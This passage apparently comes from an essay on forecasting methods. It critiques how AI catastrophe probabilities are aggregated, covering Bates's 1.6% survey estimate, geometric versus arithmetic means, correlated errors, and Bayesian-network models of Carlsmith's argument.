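Bates then took a random person's answer to the first question, another random person's answer to the second, and so on, and multiplied the six answers. Bates repeated this 5,000 times, and about half of the results were below 3%. Bates therefore concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is under 3%. The headline estimate was 1.6%.

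The headline 1.6% is a geometric mean of odds, while the ordinary average of the 5,000 results was 9.65%. To calculate the geometric mean, you convert each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiply the odds together, take the 5,000th root and convert the answer back to a probability. This method gives very low results much more influence than ordinary averaging does.

### The argument over 1.6%

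Several commenters on the essay objected that the ordinary average is the right figure for a bet. One described a game that you win only if two coins both land heads. The first coin is fair, and the second has either a 2% or a 98% chance of heads, but you don't know which. Your chance of winning is either 1% or 49%, and the average is 25%. The geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%. Someone who believed the 9% figure would refuse a bet that pays $80 for a win and costs $20 for a loss, even though it earns $5 on average.

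The simulation results also conflict with a 1.6% risk. Another commenter noticed that 7.6% of the simulated worlds had a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or 2.7%, to the overall probability.

Bates had taken the sampling method from work on why we see no aliens. In an example from Scott Alexander, God tosses a coin and creates either ten billion alien civilisations or none. The average is five billion, but seeing none is no surprise, since the coin has a 50% chance of landing tails. The example works because the average *number* of civilisations is different from the chance of seeing any, but the AI calculation already produces a chance. If a coin toss decides whether the risk is 3% or 33%, the risk before the toss is 18%.

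The case for the geometric mean is stronger when combining forecasts from different people, where it has done well in tests. Bates only weakly preferred the geometric mean and cared more about the whole distribution. In reply to one commenter, Bates compared AI risk to a house that has a 50% chance of fire each year if a bad electrician wired it and a 1% chance otherwise. Even if the average is 10%, no house has a 10% risk, and the owner should find out who did the wiring before deciding what to do.

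The comparison is a good argument for researching which kind of world we live in. But until the owner finds out which kind of house they have, the fair price for insurance depends on the 10%. The simulated worlds also may not be like the two kinds of house, because the simulation reflects disagreement among the people surveyed, each of whom might have been unsure of their answer.

### Independent inputs and shared mistakes

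The most damaging objection is that mixing people's answers at random loses the correlation between each person's answers. Averaging Carlsmith's reviewers premise by premise had the same problem. One commenter imagined two people, one who gives 10% for each of six steps and one who gives 99%. Their totals are one in a million and 94%, which average 47%. If we pick one of the two people's answers at random for each step, the average product falls to 0.545⁶, or 2.6%.

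The survey shows a milder version of this. When Bates kept each person's six answers together, the ordinary average was 17.3% instead of 9.65%, although missing answers may explain some of the gap. The geometric mean of odds rose only from 1.6% to 2.3%. Both methods therefore gave skewed results, but mixing different people's answers cut the average risk by almost half. Bates found more correlation between the answers than chance would explain, mostly involving the question about alignment, and acknowledged this as the essay's biggest weakness.

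A few extreme answers also strongly affected the result, because each could appear in many of the random combinations. Dropping the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question raised the headline figure from 1.6% to about 7%. Another commenter repeated Soares's point that listing the conditions required for survival would have made the risk look far higher.

*Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023) lists the essay among the third-prize winners, but adds that the judges didn't endorse every argument in the winning entries. The essay's point about skewed distributions is sound, but 1.6% is a poor estimate of the probability of catastrophe.

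Shared mistakes matter for the four premises too. In the example with sixteen combinations, the errors were independent. If the forecaster is instead too pessimistic about all four premises or too optimistic about all four, only two combinations are possible:

- All the inputs should be 0.2 higher: 0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.403
- All the inputs should be 0.2 lower: 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.024

The average is now 0.214, up from 0.126 when the errors were independent. A shared mistake raises the average, as rivalry did, because in both cases the high numbers occur together.

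### Models that include dependence or disagreement

A Bayesian network can represent dependence between the premises directly. It is a diagram with an arrow from each claim to the claims it affects, and a probability for each claim given every combination of its causes. The rivalry example is a very small Bayesian network.

A larger network of eleven claims about misaligned AI put the chance of a catastrophe by 2070 at 1.7%, with a standard deviation of 1.25 percentage points. The chance was 5.3% if somebody had built AGI by then. In the network, one claim can affect several others. For example, a workable design makes AGI more likely to exist, to have bad goals and to escape control. A simulation varied the inputs thousands of times to measure how much the result changed.

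The low result depends heavily on one input, the 20% probability that in 2070 AI works within systems that give it enough power to cause a catastrophe. The network requires this condition, so the total cannot exceed 20%, whatever the other inputs are, unless the simulation also raises this one. The network's author recommended more research on this figure. The standard deviation is also too small if the author was too optimistic in general and the simulation varied each input separately.

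*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an interactive version of Carlsmith's argument, built for the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project. Users can enter their own probabilities or those of Carlsmith's reviewers. The reviewers' median estimate is 9.15%. The model also fits a distribution to the reviewers' answers. On that distribution, about 10% of experts would put the risk above 17%, and about 5% above 27%.

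These percentages describe disagreement between experts, so they don't imply a 10% chance that the "true" risk is above 17%. Users can also choose how much weight to give each reviewer, and how much to give Carlsmith's premises compared with broader arguments, such as what happened with earlier technologies. Those weights are judgements too, but users can see how much they change the model's estimate.

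The model's developers hope this will help people find which assumptions they disagree about. They cite a dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, in which a similar model helped 20 of 22 organisations agree on a plan. People in that dispute could study the platforms and compare specific options. Forecasters who disagree about the four premises have much less to check their numbers against, so a model is more likely to show them where they disagree than to settle who is right.
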